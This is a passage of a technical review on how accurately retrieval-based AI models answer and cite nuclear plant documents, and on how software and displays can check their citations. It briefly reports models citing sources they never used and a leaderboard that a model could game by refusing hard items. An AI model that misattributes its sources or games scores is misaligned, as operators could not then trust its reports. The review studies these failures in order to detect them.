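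### Claims and citations in nuclear guidance

An answer can be graded as a whole, to see whether the advice was usable, or claim by claim, to see how much of the text a reader could trust. In *RADIANT-LLM*, Ndum, Tao and colleagues (2026) at Texas A&M University graded each claim made by an assistant that searches figures as well as text.

They wrote twelve questions about one report on the design of storage facilities for used nuclear fuel, and placed that report in a collection of 250 documents totaling about 16,000 pages. Experts split each answer into claims and marked a claim as hallucinated if it was false or if nobody could reasonably draw it from the available evidence. They also checked every citation, counting it as valid if the cited location supported at least one claim in the answer. This is slightly looser than the usual definition of citation precision, which requires a citation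 to support the claim it is attached to. They also recorded whether any citation led to the page or figure the question was based on.

| System | Correctness score | Hallucinated claims | Valid citations | Answers citing the expected place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT-LLM with GPT-5 and the document store | 0.875 | 8.3% | 86% | 83% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 and web search | 0.779 | 5.6% | 17% | 0% |
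| University chat service with GPT-5.2, no search | 0.467 | 39.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 0.468 | 48.6% | 58% | 0% |

The assistants hallucinated far less when they had access to documents. Without documents, 40% to 49% of the claims were hallucinated, as one would expect when the questions ask for details of a single report. One answer from the university's chat service, for example, was that a doorway monitor could detect 10 grams of uranium-233 behind lead shielding in about a second. The requirement in the report differs by orders of magnitude.

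ChatGPT with web search hallucinated slightly less than RADIANT-LLM, but over twelve questions the gap amounts to about a third of one answer, which is too small to matter. The two systems differed far more in their citations. Ndum and colleagues conclude that nuclear work needs a locally controlled document store to be accurate and traceable. Their figures support the claim about traceability well. The case for accuracy is weaker because web search achieved much of the same improvement, although RADIANT-LLM scored higher on correctness with an older model.

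GPT-5.2 on its own had the strangest results. More than half of its citations were valid, but nearly half of its claims were hallucinated. It often cited genuine regulations from memory while getting the facility's design wrong, so someone who checked only a few citations might have been falsely reassured.

The team also tested how the error rate changes as the document store grows, this time using GPT-5.2 with retrieval. With up to 20 documents, the model hallucinated no more than 4% of its claims. With 50 or more, the rate was mostly between 7% and 18%, but two runs with 100 documents and identical settings gave 46.7% and 0%.

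Ndum and colleagues attribute the bad run to randomness in how models generate text and consider it a temporary drop in performance. They may be right, but they repeated only that one setting. Ten runs are too few to show how often such drops occur, and an operator asking a question during an event gets a single run.

The error rate also depends heavily on which model prepares the documents. In a separate test, the team asked 15 questions about three textbook pages with diagrams. When GPT-4o both converted the diagrams into text and answered the questions, 48% of its claims were hallucinated. It reported no dimensions in a drawing that was clearly labelled 10 feet and 6 feet. When GPT-5.2 converted the diagrams instead, only 10% of GPT-4o's claims were hallucinated. A plant could therefore lower the error rate by using a better model to prepare its archive, even if a cheaper one answers the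 questions.

### Citing the right clause of a safety standard

In *Nuclear Compliance*, Hwang and Lee (2026) compared four commercial models on 220 questions about a safety assessment standard from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Each model used a retrieval system and had to cite the clause its answer came from. An exact match earned one point, and the right requirement with the wrong sub-clause earned half a point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.62 and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.46, with Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.0 Pro in between.

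The half points make these scores hard to interpret. An average of 0.62 could mean that 62% of the citations were exact and the rest useless, or that 24% were exact and the rest half right.

The scores are also not a fair ranking of the models, because the models did not all search with the same embedding model. Hwang and Lee found the gap between Claude and GPT-5.2 difficult to explain from existing benchmarks. But GPT-5.2's embedding model scored 59 on a general retrieval test, against about 75 for the other two embedding models, so GPT-5.2 may simply have received worse passages.

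Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote both the questions and the reference answers, then came first on a measure of how closely each model's answers resembled those references. A model's answers may well match references in its own style more easily. Some citations that lost points may also have been good, since more than one clause can support the same statement. The study shows that current systems often fail to cite the expected clause, even in a single well-organised standard, but it gives no rate for false answers.

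### The reactor operator examination

Until 2021, prospective operators of American reactors took the Generic Fundamentals Examination, which the NRC discontinued in 2022. It had 50 multiple-choice questions on plant components, reactor theory and thermodynamics, and the pass mark was 80%, with no rounding up. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) gave a language model all 14 March exams from 2015 to 2021, seven for pressurised water reactors and seven for boiling water reactors. The exams contained 697 questions after three were deleted.

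The researchers chose Gemma 4 31B, an open model that runs on a single workstation, because many utilities can't send plant documents to an outside company. For retrieval, they used seven volumes of handbooks that the NRC recommends to candidates. They also trained the model further on 3,577 questions from the NRC's question bank, with worked explanations written by a stronger model. Where retrieval was used, the table gives results for the better of two chunking methods.

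| Version of the model | Questions correct | Papers passed |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 51.94% | 0 of 14 |
| With retrieval | 64.56% | 0 of 14 |
| With extra training | 75.61% | 4 of 14 |
| With extra training and retrieval | 79.77% | 8 of 14 |

Extra training helped about twice as much as retrieval. This makes sense because the exam tests general principles and calculation more than facts someone could look up.

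Eight passes out of 14 is about what a candidate right on the pass mark would achieve. With exactly an 80% chance of getting each question right, such a candidate would pass a 50-question paper about 58% of the time, or about eight papers in 14. Hwang and colleagues make the same point, and note that nobody would call a person with that record reliably qualified.

The real exam papers took 40 of their 50 questions directly from the question bank, so the model might have seen the answers in training. The team removed every training question whose text matched an exam question. As a further check, they dropped 93 exam questions that still looked similar to a training question, and the score changed only from 79.77% to 79.80%.

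On the 2015 exam paper for boiling water reactors, the best version scored 68%, about 11 points below its average for that reactor type. The untrained model scored less than 4 points below its own average, so the paper was not especially hard. The training questions probably covered its topics poorly. A user could not have detected this gap from the wording of the answers.

The best version also did worse on questions with figures, answering 68% of them correctly compared with 83% of text-only questions. The retrieval system supplied text but no pictures.

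The exam does not cover emergency procedures, regulations or the operating limits of a particular plant, all of which candidates faced in later stages of licensing. Each exam question also comes with four answer options, unlike the questions operators ask.

EPRI has built a benchmark for the power sector from questions that 94 specialists wrote and reviewed, covering 35 fields. The leading models scored 83% to 86% on the multiple-choice questions and about 27 points lower when they had to write the answers themselves (EPRI, 2026). On the hardest open questions, the top models scored between 46% and 71%. Web search added only 2% to 4% to scores and sometimes brought in irrelevant or misleading text.

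All these scores are probably higher with newer models, but an exam result is still not a reliable estimate of the accuracy an operator will see when typing a question. EPRI also postponed testing assistants that have access to power-industry documents until a later round.

### A pilot at a nuclear utility

Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian utility with several nuclear stations, has tried an assistant with its own staff. It covered work management, procurement and stock control. Staff asked it which screen to open, what a database field meant or how to request materials. In *AI-Assisted Knowledge Access for Legacy Enterprise Asset Management in Energy Operations*, Mercier, de Costa and colleagues (2026) compared it with the usual method of searching the manuals and databases by hand.

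Reviewers accepted the sourcing of 80% of the assistant's answers, compared with 62% for manual search. On questions about where to find a screen, the assistant gave the right one 79% of the time, compared with 61% for manual search. The median task took 8.3 minutes with the assistant and 14.2 minutes with manual search.

The manual figures are the most useful part of the pilot, because hardly any other test includes them. The assistant erred on one answer in five, and staff working without it did worse. But the pilot was small, with 20 to 30 prompts and nine participants, and none of the differences the team tested was statistically significant. It also took place far from the control room, and an error such as opening the wrong screen is easy to undo.

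The remaining failures resemble those in the document tests. Mercier and colleagues list ambiguous terms, outdated procedures, questions with too little detail, and nearly identical screen codes.

Some of the same staff had earlier tested ChatGPT-3.5, a model that is now very old. In *Evaluating ChatGPT on Nuclear Domain-Specific Data*, Anwar, de Costa and colleagues (2024) asked it questions from a textbook on CANDU reactors, the Canadian design, with and without retrieval. One question was how long one class of the plant's electrical supply can be interrupted. With retrieval, the model gave the textbook's answer of five minutes. Without it, the model's answer was 72 hours, with the added claim that this allowed time for maintenance. The team scored the answers for quality but did not calculate an error rate, so the example is more useful than the total scores.

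### Adding things to the supplied text

A model given the right passage may still write something that the passage doesn't support. Software companies and universities measure this separately, mostly on news articles and other general text. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes one such test, FaithJudge, in which a language model, guided by examples that people have already marked, looks for unsupported statements in other models' summaries and answers.

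In the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), the share of responses with a hallucination ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for an open Qwen model, with GPT-4o at 15.9%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the best models of late 2026 probably hallucinate less. For nuclear documents, the most recent figures here come from the RADIANT-LLM tests of GPT-5.2 and were below 20% in every run but one.

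Lawyers met the same problem earlier. In 2024, Stanford researchers tested commercial legal research tools, some of which suppliers had advertised as providing hallucination-free citations. Although the tools retrieved material from professional legal databases, they hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if its cited source did not support it. Those tools are now out of date, but the study is still a good reason for a plant to run its own test before believing a supplier's claim.

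### Why one rate can't be set beside another

It is tempting to rank these systems by their error rates. The trouble is that the researchers were counting different things.

Some studies counted answers and others counted claims. RADIANT-LLM's 8.3% is an average over twelve answers, so it could mean that one answer was entirely unsupported and the other eleven were fully supported, or that most answers contained one unsupported claim among many supported ones. The difference would matter a great deal to an operator.

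A rate of hallucinated claims also doesn't count what an answer leaves out. In the bad run at 100 documents, for instance, one answer gave a detection requirement but omitted the limit on false alarms. Under the Fincantieri grading, that would have been a partial answer.

Partial credit for numbers causes a similar problem. For a question with a numerical answer, Ndum and colleagues calculate correctness as

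score = 1 − |answer − true value| / |true value|

A correctness score of 0.875 doesn't mean that 87.5% of the answers were right, because wrong numbers can earn partial credit. If the limit on a bearing is 95 °C and the assistant says 105 °C, the answer scores 1 − 10/95, or about 0.89, even though it could ruin the pump. The claim would still count as a hallucination.

How refusals are counted matters just as much. If an assistant gets 70 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 20, its error rate is 10% of all questions, 12.5% of the questions it answered, or 30% if refusals count as failures. All three methods are in use. Vectara, a software company that publishes a well-known hallucination leaderboard, counts only the documents that a model summarised, so a model can improve its rate by refusing the hard ones. On the reactor exam, a blank counts as a wrong answer. The Ontario pilot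 combined failures and abstentions into one figure of 7%, although an abstention might be what a plant's staff want.

Human marking is slow and expensive, so researchers often use another language model to judge the answers. Rossi and colleagues checked three such judges against human scores on 33 questions. The judges' correlations with the human scores were 0.34, 0.47 and 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Combining the three judges raised the correlation to 0.69.

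When the researchers in that study read Qwen's answers themselves, they found that imprecise questions had raised the share of wrong answers from 8% to 56%. This was the study's most important result, and even the combined judges missed it. Their scores showed little damage from imprecise questions. The judges rated how similar each answer was to the correct procedure, from 1 to 10, and a fluent answer about the wrong fault on the right pump can look quite similar.

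### From one step to a whole procedure

A low error rate per step can still add up to a high one for a procedure, because the crew needs every step to be right. If each step has the same chance *p* of being correct, and errors strike independently, the chance that all *n* steps are correct is

P(all correct) = *p*ⁿ

An assistant that is 99% reliable on each step would get a ten-step procedure entirely right about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). That rate would fall to 82% with twenty steps, or to 60% with ten steps at 95% reliability each. To get a ten-step procedure right 99% of the time, the assistant would need to be about 99.9% reliable on each step.

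Errors in real answers are seldom independent. If the search returns the wrong page, all ten steps will probably be wrong, but a good model given the right page may well copy all ten correctly. For the same error rate per step, fewer procedures will therefore contain a mistake than the formula predicts. The mistakes are harder to notice, though, because ten consistent steps from the sister unit's procedure will look normal, while an operator may spot one odd step among nine sensible ones.

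## How can software check that a cited source supports the answer?

A citation lets software test an answer before an operator reads it. The software can look up the cited page, compare its numbers with those in the answer and judge whether the page supports the claim. How many errors this catches depends on how the assistant produced the citation, how accurate the software is and whether the cited document applies to the plant.

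### Three ways to produce a citation

Most assistants write citations together with the answer, adding the number of a retrieved passage after each sentence. This takes little extra computation, but it does not guarantee that the cited passage is the one the fact came from.

Other systems finish the answer first, then search for a passage that agrees with each sentence and cite it. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches, mostly using the same small Llama model. On a set of open questions, the most advanced method of adding citations afterwards found 75% of the expected citations, while its counterpart that wrote them with the answer found 37%. On a set of short factual claims, citations written with the answer were more accurate (94% against 75%) but included far fewer of the expected ones (27% against 74%). Two library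 experts read samples from all the methods and judged that the sources fully backed 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations written during the answer.

For high-stakes work, Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the answer is written. I find this less convincing for a plant, because a search for text that agrees with a sentence will often find some even if the sentence was a guess. If the model writes 105 °C and a sister unit's procedure contains 105 °C, the search may well return that procedure as the source.

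In a third approach, the model first copies out the relevant sentences and then writes its answer from them alone. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) describes an early version, which cut the time people needed to check an answer by almost half. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) builds the whole answer from extracts and returns nothing if no document addresses the question. Answering only in extracts seems the best fit for setpoints and procedure steps, since operators have to follow the procedure's own wording anyway. It is less useful for troubleshooting, where the advisor has to connect facts from several documents.

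A genuine quotation may not support the claim beside it. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines, and told them to back every claim with a word-for-word quotation. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 each attached genuine quotations to 98% of their claims, but the quotations fully supported 37% of Claude Opus 5's claims and 76% of GPT-5.4's.

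In most failures, the quotation covered only part of the claim. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the fully supported share for Claude Opus 5 rose from 37% to 85%. The model usually had enough evidence but quoted too little of it.

### Checking an answer step by step

Suppose an assistant at Unit 2 writes, "Stop pump P-201B if its bearing reaches 95 °C, but start the standby pump first." Software could check this answer in six steps.

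1. Split the answer into claims. This sentence contains one claim about the temperature limit and another about the order of the actions. Each claim has to make sense alone, so the software replaces "its bearing" with "the bearing of pump P-201B at Unit 2". It also has to keep any conditions. "Close the valve if the leak is isolated" must not turn into "close the valve".

2. Resolve each citation to an exact passage and revision. The name of a manual is not enough. The software needs the document number, revision, page and section, and it should reject a citation to a revision that is no longer in force. A hash, which is a short code calculated from the text of the passage, shows whether anyone has altered the passage since it entered the store.

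3. Match quotations literally. Language models are bad at counting positions in a text, so *Attributable by Construction* (2026) has the model copy out a quotation and leaves ordinary software to locate it. The software tries an exact match first and then accepts the most similar stretch of text above a threshold. Near matches help with scanning errors, but they are risky in a plant. Changing one digit in a 60-character sentence leaves it about 98% similar to the original. An ellipsis can also hide the words "only if".

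4. Compare numbers, units and equipment tags by rule. The software looks for "95 °C" and "P-201B" in the passage, and treats P-201A as a mismatch. It has to convert units, tell gauge pressure from absolute pressure, and notice whether a limit is a maximum or a minimum.

5. Test whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is. A passage might give 95 °C as the temperature that triggers an alarm for P-201B, with a higher limit for stopping it. The number and the tag would match, but the claim would be wrong. The usual tool is a natural language inference model, which is a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, or a general language model acting as a judge. *VeriTrail* (2025) has its judge apply the careful-reader test for a supported claim, and allows the reader no assumptions.

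6. Look for contradicting passages. The earlier steps examine only the page that the assistant chose to cite. A further search should collect other current passages about the same pump and the same limit. If the maintenance manual gives 90 °C, the operator needs to know that the two documents disagree. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research assistants should likewise show contradictions instead of smoothing them over.

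The literal and rule-based checks are fast and give the same result every time, but they can be too strict. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a checker, sold by their company, that includes a rule for comparing numbers. In a test on general text, the rule rejected 136 claims, of which only 29 were unsupported. Journalists and web writers round and paraphrase numbers freely, whereas setpoints and equipment tags follow stricter formats, so a similar rule should work better in a plant. The plant would still need to test it on its own documents.

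### Citation recall and precision

Two measures summarise the results of these checks. Citation recall is the share of an answer's claims that their cited passages fully support. Citation precision is the share of the answer's citations that support the claim they are attached to. Here is an invented answer with five claims and six citations.

| Claim | Citations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the pump at 95 °C | A | A supports it |
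| Start the standby pump first | A, B | Both support it |
| Open the standby pump's suction valve before starting it | C | C supports it |
| Record the stop in the shift log | D | D supports it |
| Let the bearing cool for four hours before a restart | E | E does not mention cooling |

Four of the five claims are fully supported, and five of the six citations support their claim:

citation recall = 4/5 = 80%

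citation precision = 5/6 ≈ 83%

Each measure can mislead when used alone. If the assistant deleted citation E, precision would rise to 100%, but the unsupported claim about cooling would remain in the answer. If it cited an entire manual for every claim, both scores might be high, but an operator would have to search hundreds of pages.

*On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (Qian, 2024) describes ALCE as the first benchmark for automatic citation scoring. ALCE uses a natural language inference model to decide whether each citation supports its claim. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, also describes scores that compare an answer's citations with a list prepared in advance. Under that method, a good citation loses points if it isn't on the list. The figures from Saxena and colleagues for expected citations use this method, so they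 aren't comparable with the 80% and 83% above.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

A citation can fail because its source doesn't exist, because the source doesn't support the claim, or because the model never used the source. Invented sources are now the smallest of these problems. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek donated by 613 people, and found that only 1% to 2% of the cited web addresses were hallucinated. A plant assistant should show even fewer invented sources, because software can reject any citation that doesn't match a document in the store.

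Citations that don't fully support the claim are much more common. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) describes an audit of 4,649 citations that three language models made to real biomedical papers. An automated judge rated 37% of the papers as fully supporting the claim, 47% as partly supporting it and 16% as the wrong paper. A second judge put the share of wrong papers at 11%.

Amani and colleagues found a similar gap in everyday use. The citation directly after a claim supported it in roughly 30% to 46% of cases, depending on the system. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims had support only in pages that the assistant had found but never cited. These claims may well be true, but a reader can't confirm them by opening the citations. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any page the assistant had found, and these scored lowest for factual accuracy.

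Other audits have produced different figures. Narayanan Venkit (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, reports citation accuracy between 40% and 80% for search engines and research assistants that write their own answers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark on which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research assistant to 94% for Claude with web search. The audits used different questions and judges, and all of these systems searched the open web. An assistant that searches a small store of controlled documents has an easier task, so these figures illustrate what can go wrong but are weaker evidence of how often errors would occur in a plant.

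Some citation errors arise because assistants pass information through several models. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open research assistants, in which some models search and summarise and another assembles the report. The models that summarised or quoted one document at a time made mistakes in about 1% to 15% of the sentences sampled. In one assistant, a model that combined all the results of a search made mistakes in 62%.

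In the same assistant, 85% of the errors in the finished reports came from the last model, which assembled the text. About 31% of that model's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. The researchers then told it to avoid uncited information and, separately, gave it the original snippets instead of another model's notes. These changes raised citation recall by about 5 percentage points. A plant assistant should probably do the same and keep each passage attached to its source until the answer is finished.

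### Did the model use the source it cites?

A source can support a claim even if the model never used it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the source supports the statement and also influenced it. If the model answers from memory and then finds a page that agrees, the citation is "post-rationalised". Citations are unfaithful by design when the system searches for sources only after the model has written the answer.

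Wallat and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens when a model writes citations with its answer. They had Command R+, a large model trained for retrieval, answer questions from Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase that it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage for it 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if it was on the right topic but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had earlier cited it for something else.

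The 57% result shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage. This matters in plant documents because a pump's tag may appear on hundreds of pages. The result does not mean that more than half of ordinary citations are post-rationalised, since the model could have read the fact in the right passage and then cited the doctored one because it contained the same words.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used a more direct test. They replaced a number, usually a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that relied on the passages would give the false number, and one that relied on its memory would give the original. Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers came from memory. The four larger models attached a citation to at least 89% of those answers, about as often as when they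 had used the passages.

The models relied on memory more often when the false date was less plausible. One mid-sized model did so 4.6% of the time when the date was off by two to five years and 16.3% of the time when it was off by more than a century. A plant with an unusual setpoint may face a similar risk, because the model's training would favour the usual value. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave a more helpful answer that included both the date in the passages and the date it remembered, and objected that the source looked wrong.

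Abbas and colleagues also found that entailment models were no better than chance at spotting answers given from memory. They conclude that checking for support can't detect such answers. That is true in ordinary use, because the answering model's memory and the cited page usually agree. In their experiment, though, they had removed the remembered date from every passage, so a simple comparison of numbers should have caught these answers. This is a good reason to run the number check separately instead of relying only on an entailment model.

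For an operator, whether the source supports the answer matters more than whether the model used it. If the current procedure gives 95 °C, the operator can safely rely on that figure however the model arrived at it. *Citation Failure* (2025) similarly calls for models to cite relevant documents even when they could answer without them, so that readers can verify the answer. Whether the model used the source matters more when the plant changes its documents, because a model that answers from memory may keep giving 95 °C after engineers lower the limit to 90 °C. A plant can test for this by changing the number in a copy of the procedure and asking the model again.

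When an advisor explains a diagnosis, it also matters whether it used the source it cites. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes the equivalent problem in law, where a model may name a real and accurate authority that its verdict doesn't depend on. An advisor that blames a failed sensor could likewise cite a page about failed sensors without having relied on it, so the citation alone is poor evidence of how it reached the diagnosis.

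### How accurate are the checkers?

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* ranks software that checks whether documents support statements. The current test has 29,320 claims from eleven collections, including news summaries and answers to questions. People have labelled each claim as supported or unsupported. The ranking uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Random guessing would score 50%.

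The best systems have a balanced accuracy of just under 80%. Hobbs and Hinson combined three models and reached 79.5% in November 2026, level with the best single model on the leaderboard. Two checkers with similar scores can make quite different mistakes. The combined system accepted 82% of supported claims and caught 77% of unsupported ones, while one of the three models on its own scored about 78% but accepted 89% of supported claims and caught only 67% of unsupported ones.

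Small checkers do surprisingly well. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model that scored 78.1% after training to reason before giving a verdict, and 57.5% without that reasoning. A model this small could run on a plant's own computers.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the type of text. The system from Hobbs and Hinson caught 91% of unsupported claims in RAGTruth, a collection built to test retrieval-augmented models. It caught only 58% in summaries of full-length news articles, where a single wrong detail often appeared in an otherwise correct summary. The 58% figure is rough because those summaries contained only 57 unsupported claims. But a long procedure with one wrong valve number closely resembles these summaries, and none of the eleven collections consists of plant documents.

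Checkers have particular trouble when the assistant cites the right document but the wrong place in it. In the Farley tests, for example, the model cited a table for a number that was in the text. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) altered real legal citations and had thirteen language models check them. The models caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in legal briefs.

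Verma found that the models often accepted a wrong page because it discussed the same topic. Asking them to verify the specific page cited raised the catch rate but also produced more false alarms. Some of the altered page numbers may have pointed to pages that did support the claim, since legal analysts disagreed with 12% to 16% of the labels they checked. Even so, the gap between the catch rates for wrong documents and wrong pages is too large for labelling errors to explain.

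### What gets past a checker

A checker's value depends on how many unsupported claims it misses and how many supported ones it wrongly flags. Suppose 4% of an assistant's claims are unsupported, and a checker catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the supported claims. Out of 1,000 claims, 40 are unsupported. The checker catches 32 of them and misses 8. It also wrongly flags 48 of the 960 supported claims.

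Of the 920 claims that pass, 8 are unsupported, or about 0.9%. Of the 80 flags, 32 are correct, or 40%. In general, if *u* is the share of claims that are unsupported, *c* is the share of those that the checker catches and *f* is the share of good claims that it flags, then

unsupported share of what passes = *u*(1 − *c*) / [*u*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *u*)(1 − *f*)]

correct share of flags = *uc* / [*uc* + (1 − *u*)*f*]

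The 5% false-alarm rate is optimistic for current checkers. The table below applies published results to the same 4% starting rate. The last row treats every unsupported claim as a wrong-page citation, which is among the hardest errors to catch.

| Checker | Unsupported claims caught | Good claims flagged | Unsupported among those passed | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80% | 5% | 0.9% | 40% |
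| Three-model system (Hobbs and Hinson) | 77% | 18% | 1.1% | 15% |
| One of its models alone | 67% | 11% | 1.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on wrong pages in court opinions (Verma) | 37% | 4% | 2.7% | 27% |

The three-model system would cut the share of unsupported claims from 4% to about 1.1%. But about 85% of its flags would be false alarms, so staff might learn to ignore the flags. Hobbs and Hinson's checker counts a contradiction only when two of its models agree, partly to avoid this problem.

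False alarms add up over a whole answer. If a checker has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each good claim, independently of the others, about 40% of answers with ten good claims will have at least one false flag. At 18%, about 86% will. A plant could adjust the checker to flag fewer claims, but the checker would then miss more errors.

A plant could also apply the strictest checks only where a mistake could do serious harm. For example, it could send a claim about a setpoint or valve position to a person if it fails any check, and tolerate more misses in background explanations. Most of the benefit still comes from a better assistant. If 20% of an assistant's claims are unsupported, 5% of those that pass the checker in the worked example would still be unsupported, which is worse than the better assistant's rate before any checking.

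### When a supported answer is wrong for the plant

These rates don't include answers that a source supports but that don't apply to the plant. For example, the 105 °C taken from the Unit 1 procedure would pass the quotation, number and entailment checks even if all three worked perfectly.

The claim should include the unit, equipment and revision, so that "Stop the pump at 105 °C" becomes "stop pump P-201B at Unit 2 at 105 °C, under the revision now in force". The checker can then reject a page about Unit 1, as long as each chunk is labelled with its unit and revision.

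Other mismatches are harder to detect. An answer may cite a limit that applies only at full power when the plant is at half power. If an operator asks for the leak procedure when the fault is a failed sensor, every step of the answer can be correctly cited and still not help. The document itself may be wrong or may not match the equipment as installed. An answer can also omit a warning and still score 100% for both citation recall and precision.

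### Idaho's evidence chain

Some of these problems need better document control rather than a better checker. *From Data to Evidence*, by Mandelli, Wang and O'Reara at Idaho National Laboratory, describes a system for drafting nuclear licensing reports in which the evidence chain is authoritative. The language model may put the evidence into words, but every fact has to come from the plant's documents.

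When the software loads a document, it attaches a record to each chunk that lists the document's name, page, section title, loading time and a hash of the content. That record stays with the chunk through to the finished draft. A separate register marks each document as active, superseded or reference. General regulatory guidance counts as reference, and the search prioritizes active documents.

Before the model writes a section, the software estimates whether the retrieved chunks cover each required topic and lists the topics with no evidence. The model then has to cite a chunk for every factual claim and insert a visible marker wherever information is missing. Afterwards, the software compares each sentence with the evidence, using the same kind of similarity score as the search, and flags sentences that score below 0.30. A second language model can review the flagged sentences. Finally,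 the software scans the whole draft for quantities whose values differ between sections.

Mandelli and colleagues tried this on a safety analysis report for a small research reactor at Idaho State University, using about 140 documents. The first run took around 90 minutes. The model drafted 47 sections and left 201 markers for missing information. The final scan found three conflicts. In one, two chapters gave different rated powers because one source still used an older limit.

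The first draft also contained four critical factual errors. One section described the reactor's fuel as highly enriched uranium, although this reactor uses low-enriched uranium. The search had returned general guidance written for other types of reactor. The team gave the software more specific search instructions, redrafted nine sections and counted no unsupported claims in them. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't measure the error rate for new work, because the team had adjusted the instructions for those same sections.

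The similarity check is the weakest part of the design. Embedding models tend to miss negation, so a score above 0.30 shows only that a sentence is on the right topic. The sentence about highly enriched fuel may well have passed for the same reason. The conflict scan also compares values as text, so it would report 500 psi and 3.45 MPa as a conflict even though they are the same pressure.

The document records and the register would work well in an advisor for operators, but the rule for superseded documents would need to change. The Idaho system retrieves an older version when the active documents don't contain enough evidence. That is reasonable for a draft that engineers will review over several weeks. During an abnormal event, the advisor should instead report to the operator that it found no current source.

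## How should evidence be shown, and does it help people catch errors?

Software checks let some unsupported claims through and can pass an answer meant for another unit, so a person still has to look at the evidence. How a screen presents the evidence affects whether people look at it, how long they take and what they notice. Researchers have tested this mostly on members of the public who answered trivia questions or wrote short essays. None of the experiments below measured whether plant operators catch more errors with one display than with another.

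### Six ways to show the evidence

The simplest display is a link to a document. It takes up little room, but the reader has to open the file and find the passage, which can easily take more than a minute in a long manual. A better link opens an image of the right page with the passage highlighted. The reader then also sees the unit in the header, the column headings of any table and the steps above the passage. In the Farley tests, a page image would have shown the brackets that the model dropped from "[55] psig".

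A quotation beside each claim is quick to check because the reader only has to compare two sentences. But it leaves out the unit and revision given in the header unless the software adds them. A confidence figure such as 80% is even quicker to read, but it gives the reader no evidence to check.

An advisor can also give competing answers, with the case for each, or show passages or readings that count against its own answer. Such contrary evidence helps people catch errors most directly, if the software can find any.

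The times below are rough estimates for one claim, assuming that people read about 240 words a minute.

| Display | Time to check | What the reader may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a document | 1 minute or more | Everything, if nobody opens it |
| Page image, passage highlighted | 15 to 30 seconds | A condition on an earlier page |
| Quotation beside the claim | 5 to 10 seconds | The wrong unit, an old revision or a nearby condition |
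| Confidence figure | 1 to 2 seconds | The reason for the doubt |
| Competing answers | 20 to 40 seconds | A cause that none of them mentions |
| Contrary evidence | 5 to 15 seconds | Anything the software did not find |

Checking ten claims against ten quotations would take 50 to 100 seconds. That is acceptable for a maintenance question but would use up most of a two-minute window.

### Most readers don't open the sources

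In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked their own questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. Some answers came with one or five citations, shown as small numbers that revealed a web address when the reader hovered over them. Readers hovered over citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10%.

People check few references even when their task is to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) gave 12 students answers from nine AI systems and asked them to judge the answers' accuracy. The rates of hovering over references and clicking on them were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%. The students were still satisfied, mostly rating the answers above 4 out of 5. The sample is too small to compare the systems reliably,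 but the low rates fit the larger experiments.

The layout of sources affects how much people look at them more than how often they open them. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) tested 394 people who used a chatbot to research an essay. One group saw no sources, and the others saw them in a collapsible list, on cards that popped up under the pointer, in a list below the answer or in a sidebar. When the source cards were always visible, people moved the pointer over them about 24 to 27 times, compared with 4 or 5 times in the other two layouts. Some of those hovers were probably accidental, since a large card is easy to cross on the way to something else. In every layout, people clicked on sources less than once on average. They clicked least (0.32 times) with the pop-up cards, perhaps because the preview satisfied their curiosity.

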